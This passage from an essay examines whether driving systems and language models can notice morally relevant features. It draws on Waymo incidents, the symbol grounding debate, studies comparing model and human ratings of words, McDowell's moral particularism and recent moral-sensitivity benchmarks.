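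The rule does make the cars easy to abuse. In Denver in 2026, a man repeatedly stopped in front of Waymos, boxed them in with orange traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a report of at least 30 such attacks. The cones trap the cars because the cars treat them as marking a no-go zone. A human driver would see that the man had taken the cones out of the boot of a Toyota Corolla and was not repairing the road, and could get out and move them. Waymo took the cars away for cleaning, at a cost of about $2,000, and reported some of the attacks to the police. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) reports that prosecutors declined to press charges because the eggs had done no damage.

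Danger can also come from inside a vehicle. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo. The company disabled the car and called the police. If someone had mistaken the toys for real guns, disabling the car and calling the police would at least have been easier to undo than firing a shot.

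### Who may give a car orders

At a fire or crash scene, a driver has to work out whose instructions count. In the early days of San Francisco's robotaxis, a fire official told Fortune (2023) that the cars had run over hoses, blocked fire engines and driven into active fire scenes. *Will AI Technology Cause More Problems Than It Can Solve?*, a sceptical essay in VoegelinView, mentions one that stopped between a burning car and the firefighters, and another that drove through the yellow tape at a shooting scene. A human driver reads the hose, the smoke and the tape as signs that people are at work and that the usual right-of-way rules no longer apply.

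The essay also points out that a car shouldn't obey just anyone who shouts at it, and argues that it probably couldn't learn to recognise uniforms, which vary from place to place. The second claim seems too pessimistic, since the nuScenes dataset already has separate labels for police officers and construction workers. But a uniform only helps to establish the person's role, and the car still has to understand the order.

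In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then had a collision when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver knows that an order to stop still holds when a lorry hides the person who gave it. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

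The same day, Waymo filed a second recall because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California had already barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a fix.

Another freeway incident supports the sceptic's case better. Highway police sometimes slow all the traffic behind them by weaving across the lanes with their lights on, and a Waymo tried to drive past them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting one of these rolling road blocks soon after moving to California. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed back because he knew enough about police officers to infer that one swerving with flashing lights probably didn't want to be passed. One driver's memory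 is weak evidence about drivers in general, but most would probably do the same, and the Waymo software evidently didn't.

Such scenes are a normal part of driving. CarPro reports that NHTSA rejects the idea that they are rare "edge cases" companies can deal with later.

### Can a model read a gesture?

The vision-language models that developers now build into driving systems might supply some of what Hogan knew. Bossen (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested several on traffic gestures, such as an officer's hand signals or a pedestrian waving a driver on. The models had no special training for the task. One test asked them to classify each gesture and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's reports that are correct (*P*) with the share of real gestures that it finds (*R*):

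F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39. A model that scores 0.39 might find 40% of the stop signals and be right 38% of the time when it reports one. The expert baseline, which used descriptions written by people, scored 0.70. Bossen concludes that none of the models was accurate enough to trust.

These models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what a car could do now. The baseline may be more informative, because expert descriptions reaching only 0.70 suggests that some gestures are ambiguous or lose something important when people put them into words.

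Reading a gesture is also easier than reading hostility. Someone who signals to a driver wants to be understood, but an attacker may want to hide his intent. A fair test of whether a model can recognize hostility could use pairs of clips in which the same man knocks on the same window, and only the preceding ten seconds show whether he is angry or helpful. The test should also vary his race and clothes while keeping his conduct fixed, to check whether the model has learned the bias that Payne and Correll found in people.

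### Combatants and civilians

Armies face a related problem with much less room for error. The law of war requires them to distinguish combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants and other military targets. This distinction differs somewhat from the one between threats and bystanders, since a sleeping soldier is normally a lawful target, and a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and objected to leaving decisions about life and death to sensors and software. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already argued the other side, saying that a robot can hold its fire until it is surer because it doesn't need to protect itself, whereas frightened or vengeful soldiers sometimes kill civilians. The shooter experiments partly support his point about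 human error. But waiting helps a machine only if it can interpret what it sees next, such as whether a wounded man is reaching for a rifle or a white cloth.

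## Can words and images replace bodily experience?

A driver who sees a child fall off a scooter knows that it hurt, because the driver has been hurt in falls too. No driving system has had that experience, but developers can train one on an enormous amount of text and video from people who have. Whether that is enough depends partly on what gives a word like "hurt" its meaning, and partly on how well models trained on such material perform in tests.

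### Words defined by other words

If you knew no Chinese and tried to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, every definition would lead you only to more Chinese words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to explain the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the link between a symbol or internal state and the things in the world that it is about. Harnad had in mind AI programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and he argued that the symbols meant something only to the people who read them.

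His remedy was to tie a basic set of words to the senses. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, he thought a mind first forms iconic representations, which preserve the patterns objects make on the senses. It then reduces them to categorical representations, which keep only the features that identify a category. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way can learn "zebra" from a description.

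Language models work on vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but a model trained only on text seems to be stuck in the same dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five things that people mean by grounding. Applied to the word "child", they look like this:

| Kind of grounding | What it links "child" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual children |
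| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements represented in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "parent" and "young" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by the word |
| Epistemic | Facts about children in a store of knowledge |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects words to things in the world, because the other kinds link representations only to other representations. They think Harnad's remedy fails for this reason, since a picture of a child inside a network is one more representation, and something still has to make it a picture of a child.

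They set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes it possible for a state to misrepresent something. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, because it wasn't selected to carry information about it. But some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

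A language model can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote its training text had seen and touched the things they wrote about. It can meet the second when developers train it further to give accurate answers, since accuracy depends on how the world is. So Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a system can have referential grounding without images or a body.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that images and a body aren't enough. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to continue the recordings. The network would have abundant sensorimotor grounding, but it would still only be predicting the next piece of a recording, much as a language model predicts the next word. SayCan, a real system, connects a language model to a robot, but the model never learned from whether the robot's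 actions worked, so the robot added nothing to the model's grounding. In a later summary, they write that vision-language-action models are more promising because their training selects internal states that help the system act successfully.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that this solution leaves the problem unsolved. In his recent article *Language writ large*, Harnad maintains that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. He accepts that people learn a great deal from others' descriptions, but says they must first ground enough words for themselves. The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's internal states can be about things. They don't claim that the model understands those things, any more than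 a cell in the visual cortex understands edges.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a detector trained on labelled images of children probably has an internal state that is about children, because real children caused the images and training kept the state because it helped to detect children. This is less certain for an end-to-end network that has only copied drivers' paths. Its training may have selected a state for short figures that change direction suddenly, which would include most toddlers and some dogs but could miss a child sitting still on the kerb. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what such systems represent may not match human concepts.

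### A body with something at stake

Embodiment means having a body that senses, acts, needs things and can be harmed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, thought people's needs and vulnerabilities largely determine what they notice. A chair is something to sit on because human bodies bend at the knees and get tired, and he doubted that a list of facts about chairs could replace having such a body. He and his brother Stuart used driving to show how people acquire skills. A beginner changes gear at the speed her instructor specified. Later she also listens to the engine. An expert feels that the car is going too fast for a bend and slows down, without applying a rule or comparing options. Dreyfus called this kind of skill coping.

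The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* gives a related example about a coffee mug. The mug's owner knows countless things about it, such as that it would break if it fell out of the window and that it can't be sad. When a draught blows in, the only fact that matters is that the mug can hold down papers, and a machine with all the facts would still have to pick out that one.

In 1992 Dreyfus granted that a trainer could teach a neural network to make humanlike associations. He thought the network could arrive at them from its own experience only if it had human needs and emotions and a body that could be injured. A driving system meets part of this requirement, because it senses and acts, and a crash can damage it. But it doesn't need anything, and the damage matters only to people. Driving systems learn much of what they do in the way Dreyfus granted was possible, from people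 who label the images, demonstrate the driving and choose the penalties. His argument is strongest for situations that the trainers didn't foresee.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied a similar argument to cars in an essay republished by The Next Web as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021). A driver who sees something in the road can run over a paper bag but has to avoid broken glass. She will probably stop for a dog but drive on towards pigeons, which will fly away, and she may drive through a heap of snow but steer around a snowman. Mitchell doubted that more training data or more rules would enable cars to make these distinctions. She argued that babies start with some knowledge of objects and other people, and build on it by moving, exploring and getting adults to teach them. Much of what they know is so obvious that nobody writes it down.

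Developers have since overcome some of the failures Mitchell named. One of her examples of common sense was knowing that a child or a dog may follow a bouncing ball. Current language models easily answer questions about such situations, so either people had written down more than she thought or the models can infer the rest. She also expected the lack of common sense to be a major obstacle to the wide use of driverless cars, but Waymo's cars already operate in several cities and have a good safety record. She complained that driverless cars brake suddenly for harmless objects and that other drivers then run into them. Waymo's low crash rate suggests that such braking is no longer a serious danger, but it doesn't show how often the cars still brake for things like paper bags.

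Several of the failures described earlier would fit well in her essay. One car drove past a school bus to get out of its way. Another had a collision after something blocked its view of the police officer directing it. Mitchell notes that even babies of two to five months expect hidden objects to continue existing. A current language model could probably explain what went wrong in both cases. Mitchell seems to have underestimated what machines can learn from text, but she was at least partly right about how hard it is to make a car act on such knowledge.

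### How closely models match people's ratings

Comparing models' word ratings with people's can show what language leaves out. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words, using the same instructions as the thousands of people who had already rated them. The ratings covered 18 features. Seven were non-sensorimotor, such as how good or bad a word's meaning is and how exciting it is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a thing by smell or through sensations inside the body. Five were about movement, such as how much people experience a thing through actions of the foot or leg.

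Xu and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation. Put the words in order by the people's ratings and again by the model's, and let *d*ᵢ be the difference between word *i*'s two positions. With *n* words and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In a list of five words, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

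People don't agree perfectly with each other either. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's ratings resembled a person's ratings less than another person's did. The table shows how often they found no credible evidence of this:

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

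An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives the correlations for the two OpenAI models. Both were above 0.90 for how good or bad a word's meaning is, but for actions of the foot or leg they were only 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may not describe their movements often enough for a model to learn about them from text, or that such knowledge may depend more on having a body.

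Adding images to the training seems to help. GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had only text. For sight, the correlation was 0.27 with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with GPT-4. GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so this improvement alone doesn't show that images caused it. But the features most closely related to sight improved the most. In the published version, how closely a feature is related to sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement between the OpenAI models and 26% between the Google models. Ratings for touch also improved, presumably because photographs show a good deal about how things would feel. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask whether hearing, taste and smell would add more. Of these, hearing is the most relevant to a driving system, because video can include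 sounds such as screams.

A high correlation doesn't mean a model has experienced anything, since someone blind from birth could also learn to give "sunset" a high rating for sight. But the ratings do measure something a car could use, because it needs the information that burns hurt but doesn't need to feel a burn.

The four models are now several generations old, and two studies from 2026 give more detail. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, GPT-4o-mini, extra training on people's ratings of how words relate to the senses and movement. They then compared which words the model and people treated as similar. For English words, the correlation between the two rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.58, so the improvement carried over between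 languages. The model improved by learning from more human reports, still without a body of its own.

But the improvement didn't carry over well between tasks. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers and then asked it for ratings, it did no better than the original model on 5 of the 11 features. So a developer who trained a system to rate how much injuries hurt couldn't assume that it would use this knowledge when driving a car.

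Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar contrast in 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated 751 nouns, the best models' correlation with people came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people, and larger models did better. In another task, the models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers classified the answers as senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, or word associations, then checked whether models and people used each kind of answer for the same nouns. The best model's average correlation with people was only 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did, and larger models weren't reliably better.

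This contrast matters for moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and act on them. On the road, no one prompts a self-driving car to check whether a girl by the kerb is frightened. But lists of associations with abstract nouns are only weak evidence of what a system would detect in a street. Developers could also make the software run through the same questions for every pedestrian, which no human driver has time to do.

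### People who lack one kind of experience

People born blind also lack a kind of experience that most others have. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 such adults with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. The participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour.

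Colour was also the easiest feature for sighted people to describe, so the blind participants should have done best on it if they had simply memorised descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. This works well for texture, since a mammal probably has fur, but helps little with colour.

Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, replied that the way sighted people talk doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. That is plausible, because people who can all see that an elephant is grey seldom need to say so. If so, blind people may be willing to learn colours from others but rarely get the chance. They can learn a colour when people do state it, and most know, for example, that school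 buses are yellow.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues looked more closely at this kind of inference. They asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. Blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted comparison group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. Blind participants reasoned from what an object is for. One explained that fairy tale books are meant for children, and colours attract a child's attention.

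GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both groups, and it also gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful. When asked about instruction manuals, it referred to "most I've seen", although it had presumably never seen one and was reproducing how sighted people talk. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, whereas Xu and colleagues treat GPT-4 as having learned from images too. This disagreement makes the result less certain evidence of what text alone can do.

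Pain is more relevant to the moral question. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which people lack normal physical pain from birth. The patients rated the pain in verbally described situations about as highly as other people did, and were about as likely to recognise pain in a face.

The patients differed from other people when they watched videos of people getting injured without any visible or audible reaction. They rated the pain lower, disagreed more among themselves and found the videos less upsetting. Patients who scored higher on a measure of empathy rated the pain higher, a link that Danziger and colleagues didn't find in the comparison group. Other people's words and expressions seem to have made up for the patients' missing experience of pain, but the sight of an injury alone often didn't.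 Someone without that experience might therefore underestimate the pain of a child who has just caught her fingers in a car door and hasn't started to cry.

These studies don't show that a machine could manage without any bodily experience, because each group lacked only one kind. The blind participants could touch a cat, hear a dog and compare an animal's height with their own. Danziger's patients could feel fear and sadness, and their parents and doctors could tell them when an injury was serious. Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, point out that we can also judge roughly from other people's emotional reactions whether what we are doing is acceptable. A driving system gets little of this feedback beyond a honk or a complaint. The studies show that people can make up for one missing channel with the help of the others, which would not be possible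 if all of them were missing.

Machines also have the advantage of learning from far more text than any of these people could read. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. Studies of people can't show how far so much text could make up for missing bodily experience, so direct tests of models are better evidence than the analogy with people.

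### Learning "child", "hurt" and "frightened"

A driving system can learn nearly everything it needs to know about children from text, images and video. Labelled images can link the word "child" to real children, and video shows how they move. It can learn from text that children misjudge traffic and are easily injured. A human driver may remember running into the road as a child without looking. That memory is useful for driving because it helps predict what children will do, but recordings of many children are better evidence for that prediction than one person's childhood.

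The word "hurt" covers the signs of an injury, its causes and how it feels. Cameras can pick up signs such as limping or lying still, and people describe the causes of pain at length. Having a body gives drivers little advantage in understanding serious road injuries, because few have been hit by a car at 50 km/h. Crash records contain more information about what such a collision does to a child than drivers can learn from their own minor injuries. The results with Danziger's patients suggest that a system could have trouble recognising an injury nobody has reacted to yet. To learn to recognise such injuries, it would need videos that continue until the person cries out, or that come with a medical report.

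Text and video cannot supply the feeling of pain, but a system needs that feeling only under the thicker reading of "acting for the right reasons."

"Frightened" is harder because fear looks different in different people. One frightened child freezes, another runs, and a third tries to hide the fear. Language models can reproduce much of what people say about fear, but the results of Chlapanis and colleagues make it doubtful that a system would take fear into account without being prompted. Developers could test this in a simulator with two versions of the same scene. In both, a boy is at the kerb, but in one he is backing towards the road and looking at something outside the picture. The car should slow down more in that version, even without an instruction to look for fear.

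## Can a system learn from examples which features matter morally?

Morally relevant features are the facts about a situation that count for or against an action. Nobody can list in advance all those that might come up on a road, so developers rely on examples and hope that the system will pick up what mattered in them. But a system could learn how children move and how much falls hurt without learning that a child's pain is a reason to brake. An influential argument in moral philosophy implies that only a learner who already shares human concerns could pick up from examples which features matter.

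### Why there may be no formula to learn

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, says a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. Someone who notices that a friend is in trouble, and misses a party to comfort him, needs no further incentive such as a good reputation. McDowell thinks nobody could write this sensitivity down as a set of rules. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, even to their author. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Aristotle already held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part" and that judgment depends on perception.

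Rules have exceptions, and acting on one good motive can also go wrong. A driver who stops on a wide road to wave a child across means well, but she may be sending him in front of a car in the next lane whose driver can't see him. In McDowell's own example, a plan will upset one person, but another has a right to have it go ahead. A kind person has to recognise that the right is what matters here, so nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single ability to see which fact about a situation is salient. The Waymo cars that drove past school buses to get out of their way failed to pick out the salient fact, that children were around.

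McDowell also denies that a virtuous person weighs every consideration against every other. He holds that when courage requires someone to stay, the danger no longer counts as a reason to run away at all, and he calls this silencing. The braking formula given earlier instead puts the drawbacks of braking and the harm to a child on the same scale. A driver who sees a child in the road presumably gives no thought to being late. A planner can match her behavior if its penalty for hitting a child is so large that no ordinary delay outweighs it.

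In a 1981 paper on rule-following, McDowell applied the argument to particular moral concepts. A beating, a joke at a funeral and a week of silence can all be cruel. Someone who neither shared nor understood the concern behind the word "cruel" would see nothing that these acts have in common, and couldn't predict which new acts other people would call cruel. Philosophers call such concepts shapeless, meaning that the things they cover form no pattern that one can recognize in non-evaluative terms, such as who moved where and how fast. A driving system starts from such terms, because its sensors supply only brightness, distance and speed, so if McDowell is right, it is in the same position as someone who doesn't share or understand the concern behind "cruel".

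His argument is a greater problem for some of the concepts a driver needs than for others. "Dog" has a fairly definite shape, and so does "child", which depends mainly on age. But "reckless", "considerate" and "threatening" do not, and a person who poses a threat can look exactly like a bystander.

### The reply that there must be a pattern

The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn moral concepts from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, largely in agreement with each other. This would be a miracle if the cases had nothing in common that a learner could detect. They concluded that there must be a pattern connecting the facts of a case to the right verdict, even if nobody can state it briefly.

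They use a broken promise to illustrate how verdicts depend on ordinary facts. If we hear that someone broke a promise, we may think she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. None of these facts is stated in moral terms, yet each one shifts the verdict in a direction most people could predict.

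McDowell had partly anticipated this reply. He agrees that people learn from examples, and finds it remarkable how few they need. A teacher shows the pupil what to do in a handful of cases and says a little about why, and the pupil can then handle new ones. But he thinks it would be even more remarkable if the pupil had guessed a universal formula from so little evidence. He thinks the pupil succeeds because teacher and pupil share a human nature and a way of life, so they already notice the same similarities. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu also defends the view that moral concepts are shapeless and finds no compelling argument against it in the work of Jackson and his colleagues.

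Jonathan Dancy, one of the best-known opponents of moral rules, holds that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. For example, eye contact with a pedestrian usually reassures a driver, because it means that the pedestrian has seen the car. But if the pedestrian is blocking the car and staring at the passenger, eye contact is a reason to worry. Dancy thinks people can learn to handle these reversals without learning principles, and he saw support for this view in machine learning, suggesting that artificial neural networks might help to explain how people do it.

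In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks on brief descriptions of killing and letting die, each labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. He found that they could classify new cases without being given a principle. He was less convinced that they could do without principles when reclassifying cases, which people do when they notice that two of their verdicts conflict. The descriptions consisted of morally important facts, such as the motive, so the networks had to learn how to combine the relevant features but didn't have to identify them.

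Modern language models are better evidence that there is a pattern. They use words like "cruel" much as people do, even for acts that nobody has described before, though they have no childhood or body. This doesn't refute McDowell, because his outsider has only non-evaluative descriptions, while the models learned from billions of sentences by people who share the concern behind the word and kept applying it to cases. Their success suggests that a learner can follow a concern without sharing it, if it has enough text by people who do share it.

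### Many rules fit the same examples

Even if there is a pattern to learn, the system may learn a different one. Suppose that every child in a system's training recordings is on foot. The rules "avoid children" and "avoid small upright figures" then agree about everything in the recordings. (To avoid something here means to leave it extra room.)

| What is by the road | "Avoid children" | "Avoid small upright figures" |
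|---|---|---|
| Child walking, in the recordings | Extra room | Extra room |
| Adult walking, in the recordings | Normal room | Normal room |
| Dog trotting, in the recordings | Normal room | Normal room |
| Child crawling, not in the recordings | Extra room | Normal room |

A system that has learned the rule about small upright figures scores perfectly in training but then drives too close to a baby who has crawled out of a driveway. Being small and upright is a shortcut, like the dashboard light in the example of causal confusion.

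A simple count shows how common this problem is. Suppose a system describes whatever it sees by five yes-or-no features, such as whether the thing is small, upright or moving. These features have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A rule determines whether to leave extra room for each combination, so there are 2³² possible rules, or more than four billion. If the recordings include 28 of the combinations, they eliminate nearly all of the rules, but 2⁴ = 16 still fit perfectly and differ only on the four missing combinations. A camera image has millions of pixels instead of five features, so the recordings cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

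When several rules fit the training examples equally well, the system's bias determines which one it learns. That bias comes from its design and from what it learned before. Many networks are biased toward features that are easy to compute, and "small and upright" is probably easier to compute than "child".

McDowell discusses an extreme case from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4". McDowell thinks we are justified in being confident that pupils will go on correctly, but that this confidence rests on shared human reactions and not on a formula inside the pupil's head. Similarly, nobody has to show a new driver a crawling baby. She already knows that babies crawl and, more importantly, it would never occur to her that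 crawling could make a child matter less.

A learned system has no such guarantee, but earlier training can give it some of the same help. The crawling baby is an easy case for a model trained on internet images, because parents have posted many pictures of crawling babies. Cases missing from both the developers' examples and the internet are harder, and the developers can't check for them individually because they don't know what those cases are.

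Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result in 2018 about inferring what people want from what they do. Let π be a person's behaviour in every possible situation, *R* what she wants, and *p* the way she turns wants into actions, so that

π = *p*(*R*)

An observer sees only how a person acts. A driver who always brakes for children may want to protect them and act effectively on that wish. But she could also want to hit them and always choose the action that serves that wish worst, or want nothing and brake by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no number of recordings can show which is right. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

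This result matters little for a system that only copies drivers, but it does matter for one that tries to infer their goals so that it can pursue them in new situations. People get round the problem by assuming that others are roughly like themselves. Developers could build in a similar assumption, such as that drivers are mostly trying not to hurt anyone and sometimes fail because they aren't paying attention. This assumption can't come from the recordings, but it is modest and easy to state. The result is therefore a stronger objection to learning from behaviour alone than to the idea that a machine could learn what matters morally.

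### Telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it

Text is a richer source than driving recordings because people write down their reasons as well as their decisions. But text leaves open a similar question about what the model has learned. Julia Haas, Joshua May and their co-authors call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), which distinguishes moral competence from acceptable outputs. A good answer may come from reasoning about the case or from reproducing patterns in the training data, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). On familiar cases, both methods give the same answers, just as the two rules about children do.

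Freire and colleagues list two other obstacles from the roadmap. A moral verdict depends on many considerations that affect each other, so a correct verdict in one case is weak evidence that the next will be correct. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, which makes it hard to tell which is its own. The roadmap applies its standard to decisions where a plausible answer isn't enough, such as allocating organs for transplant, an example from UAB Reporter.

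Checking whether a system agrees with people is a poor way to tell whether it only imitates moral judgment. *Discerning What Matters* compares systems such as Delphi, which learned to predict people's moral verdicts, to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. That system would repeat people's mistakes, such as the common belief that multiplication always makes a number bigger. Yet Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar find in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgments.

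### A reversal when the cases get messier

*Discerning What Matters* tried to separate noticing what matters from reasoning about it. Its researchers gave 12 short moral stories from published datasets to six language models and 22 members of the public. Each respondent named the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, said why each mattered, reached an overall judgment and identified any missing information. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

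The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent *i* a score βᵢ such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

The human answers have a score of 0, so a model with a score of 0.33 would win against them about 58% of the time, and one with a score of −0.35 would win about 41% of the time.

No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four did significantly better at naming relevant features. But the stories came from public datasets that the models might have seen in training, and their writers had already removed most irrelevant details. For a second experiment, the researchers selected 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351, had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded words and bury the relevant features among irrelevant details, and asked an expert in moral philosophy to choose the best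 12. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

The table gives the scores for naming relevant features wherever they differed significantly from those of the public:

| Model | Published stories | New, cluttered stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
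| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than the public at judging how important each feature was, scoring −0.34 and −0.17. No model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This suggests that the models were weaker at moral sensitivity, or noticing what matters, but then reasoned about as well as people did.

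The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. In both experiments, the researchers compared the models with only the best human answer to each story, so that choice can't explain the change in results. But other things did differ between the experiments. Most of the judges in the first lived in the United States or Canada, while 73% of those in the second lived in Britain, and different members of the public wrote the human answers. Each experiment also used only 12 stories, so a few unusual ones could have affected the results.

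The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday cases, or the judges couldn't recognise when it did. If they couldn't, their verdicts on the models are also less reliable. On average, about 73% of the judges who saw the same pair agreed on the winner, which is better than chance, but personal taste could still have influenced many of the verdicts.

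### Do the same features come up again?

In July 2026 much of the same team published a larger test that needs no human judges. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reason in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that a competent model should name the same features as before if nothing morally relevant about a case changes. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 cases covering 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in four areas of life, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.

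Eight models, all newer than those in the 2025 study, listed the relevant features of each case with and without added noise. The noise was a short emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within the case, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Two experts checked a sample of the added details and agreed almost completely that they made no moral difference.

To compare the lists, Kilov and colleagues used software that turns a piece of text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way. For each feature in list *A*, the researchers found the most similar feature in list *B* and then took the average:

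similarity(*A*, *B*) = (1/|*A*|) · Σₐ maxᵦ cos(*a*, *b*)

Here |*A*| is the number of features in list *A*. The researchers also made the comparison in the other direction, because the lists could differ in length. To find out what a low score would be, they compared lists from 500 pairs of unrelated cases. The average scores were between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model.

With noise, the eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, well above those floors. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but mostly didn't change their content. A much smaller model from 2024 scored near or below the floor under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

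An average similarity score may not detect the failures that matter most. Suppose a model names five features in the clean version of a case. In the noisy version it names four of them again, each with a similarity of 0.9, but omits the fact that a child is locked in the car. If the closest remaining feature has a similarity of 0.6 to the missing one, the average is (4 × 0.9 + 0.6)/5 = 0.84. That is within the range the eight models achieved, even though the model omitted the most important feature.

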